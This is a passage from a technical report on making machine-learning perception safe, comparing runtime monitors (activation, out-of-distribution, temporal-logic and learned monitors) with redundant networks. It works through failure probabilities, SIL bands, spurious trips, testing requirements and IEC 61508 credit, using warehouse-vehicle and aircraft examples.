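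**Plausibility and consistency of outputs.** Other monitors check for results that make no physical sense, such as a person four metres tall, a label that flips between frames or a tracked object that vanishes in the middle of the view. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more ambitious form, in which the perception system uses its local model to predict the next sensor readings and treats a large error as a surprise. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the system can assume that something, such as a white truck against clouds, is hiding it and drive cautiously. All these checks need a first detection, so they cannot reveal a person whom the network has never detected.

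A monitor can check a network's internal activations, which may look unusual when the network makes a mistake. One common method records the activations for correct answers in the training data, sorts them into groups and draws the smallest possible box around each group. At run time, the monitor rejects any answer whose activations fall outside every box. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Engineers first identify the internal features the network's answer relies on, and the monitor then discards any answer for which those features are absent. The test is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident answer without those features.

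**Uncertainty estimates.** The monitor can use the network's own confidence score, or it can measure how much the answers vary across an ensemble or across repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. TR 5469 warns that confidence scores need careful calibration before anyone can read them as probabilities, and that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". This happens with slightly altered inputs as well as with inputs far from the training data. A confidence threshold is therefore least useful against confident errors, which matter most because a planner will act on them.

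A monitor with its own sensor and software can notice a person whom the main network has missed, because it doesn't use the main network's list of detected objects. Its task can also be easier. A car's main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian and estimate where each is heading, but the monitor can treat both as objects and put a generous safety margin around them. Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitive that the monitor's simpler picture of the scene would be more trustworthy, but hard to prove. The two pictures also differ for harmless reasons, which causes false alarms.

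**Learned monitors.** Developers can train a separate model on records of when the AI component was right and wrong. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, train one that produces readable rules about operating conditions. In one of their examples, clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67 together predict reliable perception. An engineer can read the rule and count how often the network failed when it applied. But the rule describes a type of situation, so it cannot reveal that the network has just missed a person on a clear day.

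### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A safety engineer needs to know whether a monitor rejects the network's wrong answers. For years, many researchers instead evaluated monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argued that this is the wrong test, because a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.

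A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly. In one experiment, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes was right on 94% of the original pictures and 80% of the same pictures after the experimenters brightened them moderately. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures as unfamiliar would throw away four correct answers for every wrong one.

In their main experiment, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar picture and accepts every familiar one. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures with two network architectures. The sets contained new kinds of objects, altered pictures or deliberate attacks. Even with new kinds of objects, which the network cannot classify correctly, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more with altered pictures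 and attacks.

The figure of 7% depends on the mix of pictures, and the mix in service is usually less favourable. Suppose the network is wrong on 7.5% of familiar pictures and on all unfamiliar ones. If half of the pictures are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures catches 93% of the errors. If only one in a hundred is unfamiliar, it catches 12%, because nearly all the errors are on familiar pictures. Out-of-distribution detection is still useful for noticing that a camera is dirty or that the machine has moved to a different site, but its score at detecting unfamiliar pictures cannot be used as the monitor's coverage of errors.

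Guérin and colleagues also measured six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors had to detect the network's errors or unfamiliar inputs. The box method was the most cautious only when they counted the network's errors. In a simple form, it caught 75% of those errors on average, and about a third of its rejections were unnecessary. Leaving the network's training errors out of the boxes raised the share of errors caught to 77%, with little effect on unnecessary rejections.

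### Measuring the hazards a monitor prevents

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that suit a safety argument better. Safety gain is the benefit the monitor brings, residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place, and availability cost is the useful operation it prevents. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends measuring such effects on the whole system. In a simulator, engineers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

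Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to single pictures of runways. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. They counted a picture as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures. The table shows their results, recalculated as shares.

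| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Errors caught | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal activations | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Only the activation monitor singled out the detector's mistakes, catching about twice as many as it would have by rejecting the same number of pictures at random. Random rejection would catch the same share of errors as the share of pictures rejected (second column), and the operating-conditions and out-of-distribution monitors did hardly better than that. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since the combination catches nearly as many errors as the three do separately. With all three in place, however, the system discards two pictures in five, and the error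 rate of the remaining pictures falls from 20.2% to 17.7%.

The experiment is a somewhat harsh test of the monitors. They are deliberately simple, the accuracy threshold is strict, and the operating-conditions monitor is supposed to reject a picture from outside the approach path even if the detector is right. An aircraft also takes many pictures during a landing and could wait for a better one. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

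They then altered the test pictures with blur, fog, noise and added brightness. The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error in several conditions, but often by rejecting nearly every picture. With the mildest noise, the detector was right on 68% of the pictures, but the monitor rejected 99.8% of them. This is reasonable if such conditions are rare, as Dario and colleagues argue, because a noisy camera needs repair. With medium frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of the pictures. The monitor caught only 16% of these errors while rejecting 19% of all pictures.

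The activation monitor and the detector both did worst under the strongest noise, when the detector was wrong on 82% of the pictures and the monitor caught 6% of those errors. The monitor checks the detector's own internal values, which evidently stayed inside the boxes for most of the errors.

### FAME and the rule it enforces

A monitor can do much better when engineers can write a precise rule for the detector's output over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a method for this called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers write safety requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured values may change over time. A tool turns each requirement into a small program that raises an alarm when the AI component's inputs and outputs violate it. Before deployment, the engineers try to defeat the requirements with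 simulated sensor faults, glare, rain and hidden objects, and adjust their thresholds.

They tested the method on a pedestrian detector, YOLOv4, in the driving simulator CARLA. For any object it had classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, the detector had to report a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames. Checking a rule like this takes little computation. At ten frames a second with a two-second window, for example, the monitor stores the last 20 results and raises an alarm as soon as three fall short. The monitor they tested used less than 0.1% of the processor time the detector needed.

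Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one failure it caught, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

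These are good results for a small program, but several things limit what they prove:

- With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 79% to 99%.
- Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, as Yang and Wang calculate, or one needless intervention in 28 runs.
- They report false alarms only for the ordinary runs. Harmless dips in confidence are more likely in the 69 difficult runs that the detector passed.
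- They count a failure when the detector breaks the requirement from which they derived the monitor, so the catch rate applies to that kind of failure. A pedestrian whom the detector never reports at all does not trigger a rule about objects classified as pedestrians.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose an additional rule, that the detector must not label a true pedestrian as a statue. A monitor in a moving car cannot check that rule, because it would have to know that the object is a pedestrian. Engineers can use the rule to score recorded or simulated drives, but catching the error on the road takes a second source of information. Yang and Wang say that the method is only as good as its specifications and may miss failures that do not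 show at the component's inputs and outputs.

### Whether a learned monitor has the same blind spots

A learned monitor could in principle detect signs of failure that nobody knows how to write as a rule, but it may fail where the AI component fails. If the detector misses workers in white overalls because its training pictures contained none, a monitor trained on the same pictures has had no examples of that failure either. An activation monitor may not help, because the detector's activations may resemble those for an empty aisle. TR 5469 says developers who build a monitor with AI should justify it by its independence from the main system. One of its examples is a simpler network trained on the main network's outputs and labelled data. This network can learn from the labels where the main network goes wrong, but only on labelled pictures.

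Developers have answered the objection mainly by giving the monitor information that the detector doesn't have. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor directly to predict when a detector will miss a person. Earlier monitors of this type used only the detector's own signals, but this one adds knowledge from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to catch failures in which the detector's internal features look normal. That should help with gaps in the detector's training data. It does not make the monitor's errors independent of the detector's, since even models from different companies share many errors.

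*TRIM* summarises a lidar detector's activations in each frame and looks for patterns across a sequence of frames that accompany a missed object. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that looked at single frames. This suggests that changes in the detector's state over time contain some information about failures, although the monitor still depends on the detector's internal values.

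Another answer is to search for the monitor's blind spots. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) note in *EvoEye* that learned monitors depend heavily on their initial training data and may retain large errors. Their method collects the monitor's current mistakes, generates simulated drives that resemble them and retrains the monitor on the results. They tested it on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in the CARLA simulator. With false alarms allowed on 5% of safe frames, the method raised the share of dangerous frames the monitor recognised by up to 37.8 percentage points. The median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds before the collision.

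A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 2.3 seconds, so the median warning is early enough, but half of the warnings come later. False alarms are a bigger problem. At ten frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate produces one false alarm every two seconds on average. False alarms tend to come in clusters, and a designer can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but that uses up warning time. The search also finds only the blind spots that the simulator can produce.

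The more convincing reply is to require less of the learned monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby compare architectures in which the guard has its own AI perception, trained differently from the main system's. If the two perception systems build separate pictures of the world with no cross-check, they consider the system no more assurable than one with a shared picture. If both feed a single picture, they consider the system weakly assurable. Adding a conventional emergency guard as a backup makes the whole system assurable. The learned monitor then only has to support the claim that the emergency guard rarely needs to act, as the limitation system does in a nuclear power station. Engineers can justify that claim with modest evidence, including catch rates like those above.

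### Whether a safe envelope leaves the AI component anything to do

The opposite objection to a monitor with excellent coverage is that the AI component may end up imitating it. Winther and Fredriksen raise this objection to monitors that check outputs. Such a monitor discards every output that breaks its rules, including those better than anything a conventional controller would have chosen, so it limits how clever the AI can be.

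The warehouse truck shows how this happens. Its laser scanner cannot distinguish a pallet from a person, so a cautious monitor has to assume that every obstacle may be somebody walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s. The highest speeds that the earlier stopping formula then permits are:

| Distance to the nearest obstacle | If obstacles stand still | If any obstacle may be a person approaching |
|---|---|---|
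| 5 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| 8 m | 4.2 m/s | 2.8 m/s |

If the network would nearly always drive faster than the limit in the last column, the envelope determines the speed, and a short program that reads the scanner could replace the network. The envelope is tight because the monitor receives so little information.

Winther and Fredriksen respond by monitoring the state of the equipment instead of the AI's output. In their design, the monitor reads the sensors in every control cycle and decides whether the AI or the existing control logic may command the equipment in the next cycle. The AI can stay in control until the last possible moment. The method needs equipment whose state changes slowly enough for the monitor to see the effect of a bad command and still correct it, as in many chemical processes. It improves on crude output limits and, like barrier functions, uses as much of the available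 margin as possible. It does not help the truck, whose monitor already uses speed and distance and is restrictive only because it has to assume the worst about each obstacle.

For that problem, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional guards, each designed for a narrow set of circumstances that they call a micro-ODD (an ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system may operate). For a car, they suggest emergency braking with radar in dense traffic and, on the motorway, speed control with non-AI cameras that look further ahead. In the warehouse, the monitor could use the faster column in aisles that gates keep free of people and the slower one everywhere else. The mechanism that selects the guard needs as much assurance as the guards, but a switch on a gate is easier to assure than a person detector.

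How much the restriction matters also depends on what the AI component is for. Winther and Fredriksen give the example of adaptive cruise control, where AI can make driving smoother while a separate function prevents collisions. A network that plans the truck's routes and delivery order can be useful under a strict speed limit, but one whose only benefit is driving fast among people can't be, unless the monitor can also recognise people.

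## What each route delivers in failure rate, stoppages and cost

This comparison of the two routes uses an invented example with illustrative figures. A warehouse vehicle must stop when a person is in its path, and a trained network decides when to brake. The network misses 1 person in 100, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.01. The developers can add a second network and let either one stop the vehicle, add a diverse monitor that brakes when the network fails to, or do both.

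### Failure rates

The last column of the table gives the expected number of collisions a year in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each meet one person a year. The calculation treats every missed detection as a collision, although some people would jump aside.

| Arrangement | Assumption | pfd | SIL band | Collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Misses 1 person in 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
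| Two networks | They fail independently | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Two networks | The second misses 20% of the people the first misses | 0.002 | 2 | 2 |
| One network and a monitor | Monitor coverage is 95% | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Two networks and a monitor | Networks as in row 3; the monitor still catches 95% of their shared misses | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Two networks and a monitor | The same, but it catches only 80% of their shared misses | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.4 |

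A value on the boundary between two bands belongs to the lower level, so 0.0001 just falls short of SIL 4.

In every row, the pfd is the first network's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that also get past the other safeguards. A monitor with 95% coverage therefore gives the same pfd as a second network that misses 5% of the people the first one misses. The monitor has the lower pfd here only because the example assumes that fewer of the first network's misses get past it. In the experiments described earlier, a second digit-reading network repeated half of the first one's errors, and three runway monitors together missed about half of the detector's errors. A share of one half gives a pfd of 0.005 on either route, which is in the SIL 2 band.

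The last two rows show why developers who combine the routes need to state the dependence between them. A person whom both networks miss is probably hard to see, and a monitor that uses similar information will miss such people more often than it misses other people. If its coverage of the shared misses drops from 95% to 80%, the pfd is four times higher, and adding the second network hardly improves on the 0.0005 that one network and a monitor achieve.

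The pfd bands in IEC 61508 also assume that the function has to act at most once a year. A vehicle in a busy warehouse might meet two people an hour. With a pfd of 0.0005, its safety function would fail 0.001 times an hour, 100 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. It would need a pfd below 0.000005 to reach even SIL 1.

A failure rate within a SIL band is not enough to claim that SIL. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the standards apply the target probabilities only to random hardware faults. For software, the standards prescribe development measures without saying how effective they must be. An assessor would want evidence of both the failure rate and the development measures, so a network trained without any accepted measures cannot claim a SIL on its failure rate alone. The figures in the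 table also exclude hardware failures. If the sensors and brakes fail on 0.0006 of demands, the monitored vehicle's total failure rate rises to about 0.0011, which moves it down to the SIL 2 band.

Adler and Klaes put the typical error rate of trained classifiers between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The network in the example is therefore typical, and it cannot get beyond SIL 1 without one of the two routes.

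### Stoppages

Suppose the network makes 10 decisions a second and brakes when no one is there once in every 10,000 decisions. A vehicle that runs around the clock makes 864,000 decisions a day, so it has about 86 spurious trips. At half a minute each, they stop the vehicle for about 43 minutes a day.

If either of two such networks can stop the vehicle, the vehicle has about 173 spurious trips a day when their false alarms never coincide, and about 156 when 20% of them coincide, as with the misses. The following table uses the same overlap for the other voting arrangements, except that the monitor's false alarms are assumed not to coincide with the network's.

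| Arrangement | pfd | Spurious trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.01 | 86 |
| Two networks, either can stop the vehicle | 0.002 | 156 |
| Two networks, both must agree to stop | 0.018 | 17 |
| Three networks, two must agree to stop | 0.002 to 0.006 | 17 to 52 |
| One network and an equally noisy monitor | 0.0005 | 173 |
| One network and a monitor with a tenth of the false alarms | 0.0005 | 95 |

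The three-network row has a range because the overlap between pairs doesn't determine how often all three are wrong together. Voting still gives the best balance if developers cannot accept more stoppages, since it cuts both misses and spurious trips. It would cut them much more if the three networks failed independently, to a pfd of 0.0003 and one spurious trip in about 39 days.

The count treats each false alarm as a separate stop. In practice, false alarms come in bursts, so there would be fewer stops but longer ones.

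Spurious trips matter more when real demands are rare. At one demand a year, the monitor in the example prevents about one collision in 105 vehicle-years and, if it is as noisy as the network, causes about 3.3 million spurious trips over the same period. At ten demands a day, it would prevent about 35 collisions a year with the same rate of spurious trips. A vehicle that seldom meets anyone therefore needs a much quieter monitor, and its staff are also the most tempted to bypass a monitor that keeps stopping the vehicle needlessly.

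### Machines that cannot simply stop

Stopping is a safe state for the vehicle, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so a spurious trip can itself be the hazard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider one-out-of-two arrangements most appropriate for systems with a safe state. For systems that must keep running, they examine a "monitored architecture", in which one channel performs the whole function and the monitor can only raise an alarm. After an alarm, the rest of the aircraft ignores that channel and another subsystem takes over. The monitor therefore keeps a wrong output from being used, but the function is lost unless another subsystem can supply it.

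In one of the two incidents they describe, in May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data on an avionics bus were plausible, and it treated a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a faulty bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as its designers had specified, triggered a reset that blanked the instrument displays for a while during the recovery.

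In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run empty, while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level and produced a warning, but the warning computer ignored it because the designers had programmed it to unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and seems unlikely to cause false ones.

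By the same arithmetic as in the warehouse example, if a monitor takes control from an aircraft's network 86 times a day and the fallback fails once in 100,000 takeovers, the takeovers alone cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour. Aircraft makers have to show about 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure. To reach that, the monitor would have to take over tens of thousands of times less often, or the fallback would have to be that much more reliable. A one-out-of-two pair has the same problem with twice the trips, and it cannot choose between its channels when they disagree. Three voting channels can keep operating through a disagreement, which is the strongest practical argument for the built-in route in machines that cannot stop.

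### How many tests a figure needs

The most direct evidence for a pfd in a safety argument comes from running the complete system on many demands. If the true pfd is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. About 3/p failure-free tests therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the pfd is below p. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/p.

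| Claimed pfd | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% | Time for the 95% test at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1,500 | 2,300 | 50 hours |
| 0.0005 | 6,000 | 9,200 | 200 hours |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1,000 hours |

Each test is a complete encounter with a person or a dummy.

A system whose pfd equals the claim passes the test only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, its true pfd must be about a quarter of the claimed figure. But if developers retrain the network after each failure and try again, and its true pfd stays at the claimed value, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. Littlewood and Wright studied how many failure-free tests to require after an earlier run has ended in a failure.

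Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets out the conditions for using such figures. The test inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in service, the testers must detect every failure, and the chance of failure must not depend on what happened before. To illustrate the first condition, he describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination occurs now and then in service but never in the test records, the software will fail in service even though the inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, developers had deliberately avoided satellite positioning, but the software stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

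Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the method for most software. They give the example of a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and then fails. A program that mishandles 29 February can run for almost four years without failing. They also note that any change to the software restarts the test.

The counter example does not apply to a network with fixed weights and no memory, because the network's answer depends only on the current input. It does apply to the tracking software around the network, which keeps a history. The leap-day example applies fully to the network, because a test that runs through the summer contains no winter coats, just as the program's first three years contain no 29 February.

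The number of tests also depends on which end of the SIL band the developers aim for. For SIL 2, Ladkin gives 300 demands at 95% confidence, enough to support a pfd below 0.01. The annex to IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reprint gives 3,000, enough for the strict end of the band. The annex sets no requirements.

On either route, demonstrating the failure rates that aircraft need would take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this is true of both fault-tolerant and ordinary software. Developers who build in redundancy still have to test the redundant system to the same failure rate, unless they can justify multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

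### Charging the network's errors to the budget

Another way to justify a figure is to treat the model as a statistical estimate and include its uncertainty in the calculation. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, propose allocating part of the budget for dangerous random failures to the AI.

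In their example, a system sorts objects into two groups by comparing a single normally distributed measurement with a threshold. For the vehicle, the groups could be "person" and "clear aisle", with lower values for a person. Some people will produce values above the threshold and be misclassified, with a probability α that follows from the distribution. The developers must also estimate the distribution's mean and spread from a sample, and the true values may be worse than estimated. Braband and Schäbe therefore use the unfavourable end of a confidence interval for each. Each interval has a probability γ of not containing the true value, so they assign the AI a failure probability of α + 2γ.

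A SIL 1 function may have a pfd of up to 0.1. In this allocation, half of that goes to hardware failures and half to the AI. The AI's 0.05 is split equally between α and 2γ, at 0.025 each.

The method causes more spurious trips when there is less data. If the developers knew the distribution of values for people exactly, α = 0.025 would put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above its mean. With a sample of 100 people, using the unfavourable ends of the two intervals raises the threshold to about 2.56. Suppose clear aisles have the same spread and an average 4 standard deviations above that for people. The system then mistakes 2.1% of clear aisles for a person if the distribution is known exactly, 7.4% with a sample of 100 people, and about 2.4% with a sample of 10,000.

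The method is strict when applied to the warehouse vehicle. A SIL 3 function needs a pfd below 0.001, and an equal division allows the AI 0.0005. The monitored network's estimated pfd already reaches that limit, leaving no margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the developers know the form of the distribution, which nobody knows for camera pictures. The proposal also departs from IEC 61508, which keeps software faults out of the random-failure budget, but its main advantage is that it makes the developers state a figure for the network. Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid the full assessment. Either the AI has no influence on safety, or, in the monitor route, a sufficiently simple conventional system with the required SIL checks all the AI's dangerous decisions and blocks those that could do harm.

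### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby show when engineers may multiply two probabilities without testing the combined system. Their work came from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software had no faults. The target for that system was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down, and it might have no design faults at all.

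Let channel A be the complex one, with a pfd of p_A. Channel B is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", which means that it may be free of any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. Let p_B be the probability that it is not perfect. The system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

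P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't depend on the demand. When A fails, the demand was probably difficult, so an ordinary second channel is more likely to fail too. But B is no more likely to contain a fault, because any fault was there before the demand arrived. The bound therefore avoids the problem of overlapping failures, which two networks cannot avoid.

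Assessors never know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a term C, the probability of a fault common to both:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

The suggested value for C is 10⁻⁵, following a British practice of not accepting lower claims. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is approximately p_A × p_B + C = 2 × 10⁻⁵. (The full formula multiplies the product by 1 − C, which makes almost no difference.) The bound cannot fall below C, however good the two channels are.

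For the warehouse vehicle, A is the network, with a pfd of 0.01. The monitor could be the short program described earlier, which brakes according to the vehicle's speed and a laser scanner's distance reading. If the assessors think there is 1 chance in 100 that it contains a dangerous fault, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.00011. This is in the SIL 3 band and about a fifth of the figure for a monitor with 95% coverage.

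A monitor that misses 5% of the network's errors is different from one with a 5% probability of being imperfect, even though multiplying either figure by the network's failure rate of 0.01 gives 0.0005. The first monitor is certainly imperfect, so its probability of imperfection, p_B, is 1 and the bound is no better than the network's failure rate alone. The bound is therefore useless for learned monitors, and developers who use them have to measure how often the monitor and the network fail together, as they would for two networks.

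The bound has several other conditions:

- **Simplicity and evidence.** Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple channels, especially if the developers prove the software correct by formal verification. They admit that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.
- **No failures.** A single dangerous failure in the final tests destroys the claim, and the developers must replace the whole channel.
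- **Little in common.** Shared sensors, power supplies or switching logic need their own failure estimate.
- **The right property.** Perfection means that the monitor reacts whenever its condition is met. Whether the condition matches the hazard is a separate matter, and engineers have to measure it as a reliability.

The last condition matters most for the vehicle. A scanner that sweeps at shin height will not detect somebody who leans out of a rack above the beam. If 1 encounter in 1,000 is of this kind and the network misses half of them, these misses add 0.0005 to the pfd, more than four times the bound.

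Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a pfd small enough to make no practical difference.

Littlewood and Rushby treat spurious action in the same way. The monitor's rate of spurious trips is at most the rate it would have if it were imperfect in this respect, multiplied by the probability that it is. They add up the risk of a one-out-of-two system as

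c₁ × d × (C + p_A × p_B) + c_A × f_A + c_B × f_B × q_B

where d is the rate of demands, c₁ is the cost of a missed demand, and c_A and c_B are the costs of a spurious trip by each channel. The rates of spurious trips are f_A for channel A and f_B for an imperfect channel B, and q_B is the probability that B is imperfect in this respect. Only the first term becomes smaller when demands are rare, because a channel can trip for no reason at any moment.

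If a spurious trip is dangerous, they think the monitor needs a very strong claim, such as q_B = 10⁻⁶. Failure-free tests of the monitor can bring f_B down to around 10⁻³, and a q_B of about 10⁻³ may then be enough. These figures don't cover trips caused by a monitoring condition that is too crude. The monitor on Flight 903 would still have blanked the displays even if it had been perfect in this sense.

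### Development effort and computing load

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares five ways to bring a trained component into line with functional safety standards. It scores each on four criteria, from 0 (no effort or cost) to 3 (significant or difficult). The scores are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Approach | New development | Hardware | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
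|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Three or more redundant trained components | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Assessment of the training process | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Statistical evaluation of the dangerous failure rate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The two routes get the same score for hardware. Redundancy scores worse mainly on difficulty, because teams have to make the components truly diverse. It may also require more paperwork, since Morikawa and Matsubara say each redundant component may still need the safety measures of the SIL originally assigned to the function. With a sufficiently independent monitor, the trained component can count as unrelated to safety, and only the monitor has to meet the SIL.

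After retraining, monitored and redundant systems both need a new integration test, but a redundant system also needs a new test of the component. This extra testing adds up with every update, so it matters far more to a developer who retrains monthly than to one who freezes the network for ten years.

The totals weight every column equally, which suits few projects. A manufacturer of one special machine pays for development once and for one set of hardware. For a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, hardware cost dominates, and Morikawa and Matsubara score the two routes equally on it. Their redundant option has at least three components, so a pair should cost less. Monitoring seems cheaper overall, but the evidence is the opinion of two engineers.

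*DUA-D2C* (2024) reports that a standard ensemble of five image networks uses five times the memory of a single network of about 1.4 million parameters and has five times the delay. The delay figure assumes that the networks run one after another. On five processors the delay would hardly grow, but the hardware would cost more. The paper uses this comparison to promote a method that merges several networks into one after training, which also removes the separate channels that a voter needs. *NAPER* (2025), which protects networks on small devices against hardware faults, uses only one redundant network to save memory. It also notes that training a second network from scratch can be difficult when the first came from somebody with far more computing power. Companies that buy a pre-trained model are usually in this position.

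Several networks on one computer can also disturb each other's timing. This makes it harder to guarantee when each result will arrive, according to *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026). Its method processes fewer camera frames and only the important parts of them. This cut the delay in combining results by a factor of more than 2.6 on recorded drives, so good engineering can reduce some of the timing problem.

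Delay alone can make a car crash. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the experimenters added an artificial delay to networks that drive a car. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds the number of collisions jumped, and at 200 milliseconds the car crashed on 83% to 100% of the routes. A second network that runs after the first on the same processor could by itself use up the delay the car can tolerate.

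The effect on the warehouse vehicle is smaller. The stopping formula used earlier assumes that the vehicle may keep accelerating until the brakes take effect, so an extra tenth of a second of delay raises the required gap at 4 m/s from 7.5 to 8.2 metres. About 0.45 metres of the increase is extra travel before the brakes take effect, and the rest comes from braking from a higher speed. The extra delay occurs on the built-in route if the voter has to wait for a slower channel, and on either route if the system requires one more alarm in a row to suppress spurious trips.

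A simple monitor adds little computing load, as Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor showed. If a monitor has its own scanner and its own path to the brakes, the network's delay does not add to the stopping distance. Developers can then use a larger and slower network, as long as it detects people early enough that the monitor seldom has to brake.

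## What standards and regulators give credit for

Besides a low failure rate, an assessor needs evidence about systematic failures. IEC 61508 grades an element's protection against these on a separate scale called systematic capability (SC), which runs from SC 1, sufficient for use at SIL 1, to SC 4, sufficient for SIL 4. The standard's rules for combining elements determine how much a second network or a monitor adds to a safety claim.

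### Combining elements under IEC 61508

Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, gives the example of a temperature sensor with a systematic capability of 2 (SC 2). The grade covers one stated function, measuring temperatures from 0 to 100 °C, and holds only if the user installs and maintains the sensor as its safety manual prescribes. The manual for a trained network would also have to specify the inputs the network is suited to, because its error rate depends on them.

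Manufacturers usually earn the grade by applying the standard's recommended techniques from specification to maintenance. This assumes a written specification, which a person detector lacks. Manufacturers can also rely on a record of successful use, but it has to come from comparable conditions, and every retraining starts a new one. Existing software has a separate path.

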